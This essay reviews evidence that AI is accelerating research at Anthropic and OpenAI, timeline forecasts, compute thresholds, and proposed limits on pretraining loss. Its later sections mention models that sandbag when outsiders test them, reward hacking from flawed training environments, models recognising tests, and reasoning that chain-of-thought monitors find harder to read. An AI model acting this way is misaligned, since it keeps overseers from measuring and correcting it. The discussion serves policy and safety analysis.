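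Her argument is fairly strong for the comparison with the past, but weaker for the comparison with a world without AI, which her summary of the rule leaves out. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI's share stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double what Anthropic could manage without AI.

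The comparison with the past also has a weakness, because Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before late 2025. If so, its fastest earlier pace was higher than the one METR used. But the policy also counts what Anthropic expects, so a confident forecast of further acceleration would be enough to meet the threshold. On the public evidence, Anthropic is close to the threshold and may well be past it. The company decides for itself whether it has crossed, and its estimate of progress without AI is the number outsiders are least able to check.

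### From a faster pace to a date

Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher if overall progress has doubled. Her argument has three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through more training compute and through better methods. If both used to contribute equally and only methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
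2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, discoveries grow with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace of discovery therefore takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10.

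A tenfold gain here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including thinking and meetings. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, in informal polls. This agreement is weak support, because the staff voted with emoji reactions and METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

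Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. How soon it would arrive depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before, and its speed doubles again each time models improve by a certain amount. The table shows how long it would take to make the progress that would have taken six years at the old rate.

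| Progress needed to double the speed again, in years of the old trend | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Speed never rises again | 36 months |
| 4 years | 22 months |
| 2 years | 15 months |
| 1 year | 8.5 months |

All four cases start at the same speed, so a forecaster could not identify the right one even with a perfect measurement of today's pace. The forecaster would need several accurate measurements over time, and METR has trouble measuring the pace accurately even once.

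The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive published forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

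The revised forecasts concern the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, which is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

| Method | Main assumption | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement | Progress stays at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | The gain keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
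| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | The recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Filter the group's older model | AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now expect this system in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

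The methods agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because they share much of their data. Several use figures from Anthropic, and two rely on its staff's opinions in at least one version. The February date is the least trustworthy. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, although such futures were very unlikely under their model. If that estimate is too high, they kept the wrong futures. Their median date became later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May. They tried to work out why the original model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

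The speed-up for all developers would have changed much less. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it sped up progress about 1.3-fold. That is at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Why the acceleration might fade

Compute for experiments is the most obvious bottleneck. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, ten times as much labour gives only about three times as many discoveries if compute stays the same. The real limit could be tighter. Once every chip is busy with a well-chosen experiment, extra labour adds almost nothing. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the details,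 so outsiders can't judge how carefully METR ruled out such a bottleneck.

Diminishing returns also work against compounding. As researchers use up the easy improvements, AI has to help them more each year to keep progress at its faster pace. Progress accelerates further only if AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

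Part of the measured acceleration could also have been a one-time gain. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted well. In that case, progress would still have sped up, but by less than METR's main estimate.

The index is becoming less reliable as models approach the maximum score on more of its tests. It also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, while much of research is deciding what to try. Naam, who thinks benchmarks overstate practical ability, calculates that benchmark trends implied an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its own work, which would be about 12 minutes.

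A horizon of 12 minutes makes full automation in 2027 look much less likely, but it doesn't rule out a large speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. AI can help with that by doing many short tasks, while people still choose the experiments.

Another year of data would separate the main possibilities, provided that Anthropic doesn't deliberately slow down and the tests can still measure its models. If the acceleration was a one-time jump, by late 2027 the company should make about as much progress as it used to make in a year. If the pace stays doubled, it should make two years' worth. If the pace also doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, it should make about 3.4 years' worth. Outsiders will be able to tell these possibilities apart in time only if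 Anthropic publishes dated scores for its unreleased models.

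## Can rules rest on something easier to predict than capability?

In December 2026 Anthropic published dated scores for three unreleased models, as part of a debate with OpenAI about how to limit AI development. Both companies wanted limits that developers could apply without first predicting what a model will be able to do. One way is to base the rule on a quantity that the developer knows before or during training, and treat it as a stand-in for ability. The law already uses training compute this way, and OpenAI has proposed using pretraining loss.

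### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The developer must then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, as 机器之心 notes.

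Compute is convenient to regulate because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance. The developer therefore knows before training starts whether the rules will apply, and nobody has to agree on a test of capability.

But a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods become 10 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP next year and 10^24 the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold. Post-training can also improve a model greatly while adding little to its training compute, as it probably did with OpenAI's o1.

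Caputo (2025) warned early in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were relying on pretraining scale just as companies were turning to reasoning. The paper also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". That concern has held up less well than the warning about the law, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster than ever in 2026.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so they fell below the threshold in both American laws. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit its own pace. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If methods improve 10-fold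 a year, that change would offset only one year of progress.

### OpenAI's common limits

Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods as well as the size of the run. In November 2026 Pachocki argued that developers should use it as a shared measure and published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model scored 0.732.

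The differences are easier to understand as probabilities. Since e^(−0.99) is 0.37, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 typically gave it 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 47%.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%. He says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. His main evidence is that surprising abilities have appeared before as loss fell. overfeed.news reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

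This is a weak forecast by the usual standards. It gives a range of losses but no specific ability, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it. OpenAI also noticed the link with mathematics only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

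However, a limit may not need a list of abilities. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal's central passage, under which developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set another limit and milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He expects the main ways of checking for misaligned behaviour to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising tests.

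The proposal has advantages for forecasting. Scaling laws can predict loss from small runs, and a developer can watch the loss during training and stop when it reaches the limit. Marin's best registered forecast had an error of 0.2%. At a loss of 0.70, that would be 0.0014, and the loss of OpenAI's models has recently been falling by that much about every three days. Tests of ability often run out of hard questions, but loss can keep falling until only the part of text that no model can predict is left. Loss can also be measured before reinforcement learning, a stage that could itself be risky.

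### How soon would the limit matter?

The answer depends on whether the recent pace continues. Cotra and Denain left out the unreleased model, fitted two straight lines to the rest of OpenAI's figures, and dated the roughly sevenfold acceleration to February 2026. METR has since put the new rate at four to ten times the old one, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

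This table starts from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026. The middle row uses the average pace over the about four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Pace | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 17 months | 28 months |
| Average of the whole period | 0.057 | 7 months | 11 months |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 2.5 months | 4 months |

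If the recent pace continues, OpenAI will enter the window in early 2027, which leaves very little time to agree on a limit, let alone develop a new way to monitor models.

The average pace may be the better guide if OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have followed it with a few larger runs, using compute it already had. If so, most of the acceleration is a one-time gain. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out, but doesn't claim it is certain.

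It fits an odd pattern that Mowshowitz points out in the data. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. The long flat stretch makes the later fall look steeper.

Part of the break could also come from the way OpenAI measured loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its test text is small. Recent models also train on more code, so a test made of code might make them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of that problem in models with public weights, whose losses on code, web text and a mixture of texts were strongly correlated.

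OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokeniser that uses fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token. If the chart doesn't correct for this, it may hide some earlier progress, which would make the break look bigger than it was. But the change came in 2024, so it can't explain why loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

Outsiders need more data to separate these explanations, as Cotra and Denain also discuss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against training compute. If OpenAI's models stayed on the old curve, the company simply used more compute, but if they dropped below it, its methods or data improved.

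Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in response to Pachocki. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. The best unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November, a pace of about 0.043 a year since April, which is roughly twice as fast. The released models alone show a much smaller change in pace. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a less clear acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

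### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan thinks loss is excellent for research and for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. One of the three drawbacks he sees to using it as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 lists the losses Kaplan published beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Losses are comparable only within one company, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different texts.

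| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index but only 0.002 apart in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Recent models with similar loss still differ in score, but by less. Fable 5.2 scores almost four points above the August model, with practically the same loss.

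Faster progress in loss also doesn't always show up in capability indexes. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor a similar one from METR shows a break at that time. Techkoll describes a research note of 5 December in which METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that test scores also depend on how well a model uses a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. According to the note, progress in this can raise scores while loss hardly moves, and the balance between the two kinds of progress has varied at OpenAI. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its reports. If it is right, no fixed table can convert loss into ability, and a loss limit that is safe one year may be too loose the next.

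How much too loose? Ivanov made the best available estimate, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. The method was to fit a formula of the form

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date,

where b should be negative and c is the yearly gain for models with the same loss. Ivanov adjusted the losses so that different tokenisers didn't affect them. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so models with the same loss improved 52% as fast.

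If this holds for the leading companies, freezing pretraining loss would at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does. Progress could be faster than this estimate implies, because companies would put more effort into post-training if they couldn't improve pretraining. It could also be slower, since post-training might run out of easy gains without better base models.

### Making the number comparable

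Davidmanheim's main objection is that Anthropic's tokeniser splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI's. Loss is averaged per token, so this makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. For example, if two models each have a total loss of 700 on the same file, but one tokeniser splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56.

This is easy to fix by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives both models the same score. OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment was simple and that the company had not made a specific proposal yet. Choosing the text is a little harder, because OpenAI's code and Anthropic's test set are both private. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that an outside body could collect new text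 and test every company's models on it. That body would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss.

A company trying to avoid a limit would want its model to have a misleadingly high loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give that letter a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite on any text that contained a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

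Nobody would get away with that, but there are subtler ways to do it, which is Kaplan's second drawback. Developers usually lower the loss towards the end of pretraining by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. A company could change this last phase, record a worse loss and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. It could also train the model on a different objective, such as filling in whole passages at once, or let the format of the training data drift from the test's. Some of these changes could have legitimate reasons, so an auditor might not be able to tell whether a company was cheating.

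机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that a worse loss costs a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for loss. To lower its score on a capabilities index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the result. That is a good argument for the index, though a company could also make the model underperform only when outsiders test it.

Auditors can make loss harder to game by reading the training code and briefly training the model further on ordinary text. If the loss drops sharply, the original figure was misleading. This extra training is a form of elicitation, but it should be easier than eliciting a dangerous skill because everyone knows what the model is supposed to do. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called loss very easy to game, while Davidmanheim thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

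### Would a limit push companies towards riskier training?

Kaplan's third drawback is that a limit on pretraining gives companies a reason to use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning. They could include ordinary next-token prediction in the reinforcement-learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. He thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards), and a mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score by any means. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

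He supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Larger base models therefore seemed to learn good behaviour better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. The comparison is also indirect, because it shows what happens when the base model gets stronger. Under a limit, companies would instead add reinforcement learning to a weaker base model, and the four scores don't isolate that effect.

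OpenAI has reason to worry about stronger base models because it found that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two risks, so it is unclear whether a limit on pretraining alone would make models safer at a given level of ability.

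### What happens when the limit is lifted

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project conclude that a loss limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI development. They worry less about comparing companies than about progress that builds up unused.

Suppose developers stop at a loss of 0.70 for a year but keep finding better methods at the 2026 pace. When the limit ends, the next model could reach about 0.54 in one step. That would be a bigger drop than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and tests on models at 0.70 might give little warning of the new model's abilities. Someone could also steal the methods during the pause and use them immediately. If gw is right about OpenAI, its 2026 models are a mild example of what happens when a company applies two years of research at once.

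Other kinds of limit have the same problem. A company that moves compute away from capabilities research can move it back, and one that delays using its new models can later start using them. Larsen and colleagues point out that the build-up makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would prefer Pachocki's plan if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute or delay the use of new models, and doubts that anyone will soon know how to show that continuing is safe.

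The AI Futures researchers also think companies may be able to turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. Such a system could probably build smarter AI without breaking the limit. They still support the proposal in its present form, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add further restrictions later. Pachocki's post doesn't say who would judge compliance.

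### Adding measures that come later

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, mainly a capabilities index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much of that research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

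These measures are closer to the dangers that a limit is supposed to prevent, but most aren't available until a model exists. If developers agreed to stop at an AECI of 190, a company would find out that it had crossed the limit only after reinforcement learning had produced the model. It would then have to protect the weights and resist using the model for its own research. Forecasting the score would bring back the difficulty of predicting capability, which a loss limit avoids.

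Kaplan partly addresses this by focusing on the period just after training. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators test unreleased models, with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed that companies wait a number of days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait requires no forecast, but it is useful only if the evaluators can find a dangerous ability within that time.

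Developers could combine the two approaches by setting a loss at which training stops for a review, and using the later tests to decide whether it may continue. As reinforcement learning improved, they would have to lower the permitted amount of post-training or tighten the loss limit. Ivanov estimates that models at the same loss gain about seven points a year. That is as large as the difference between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best unreleased model in November, so a limit left unchanged would be out of date within a year.
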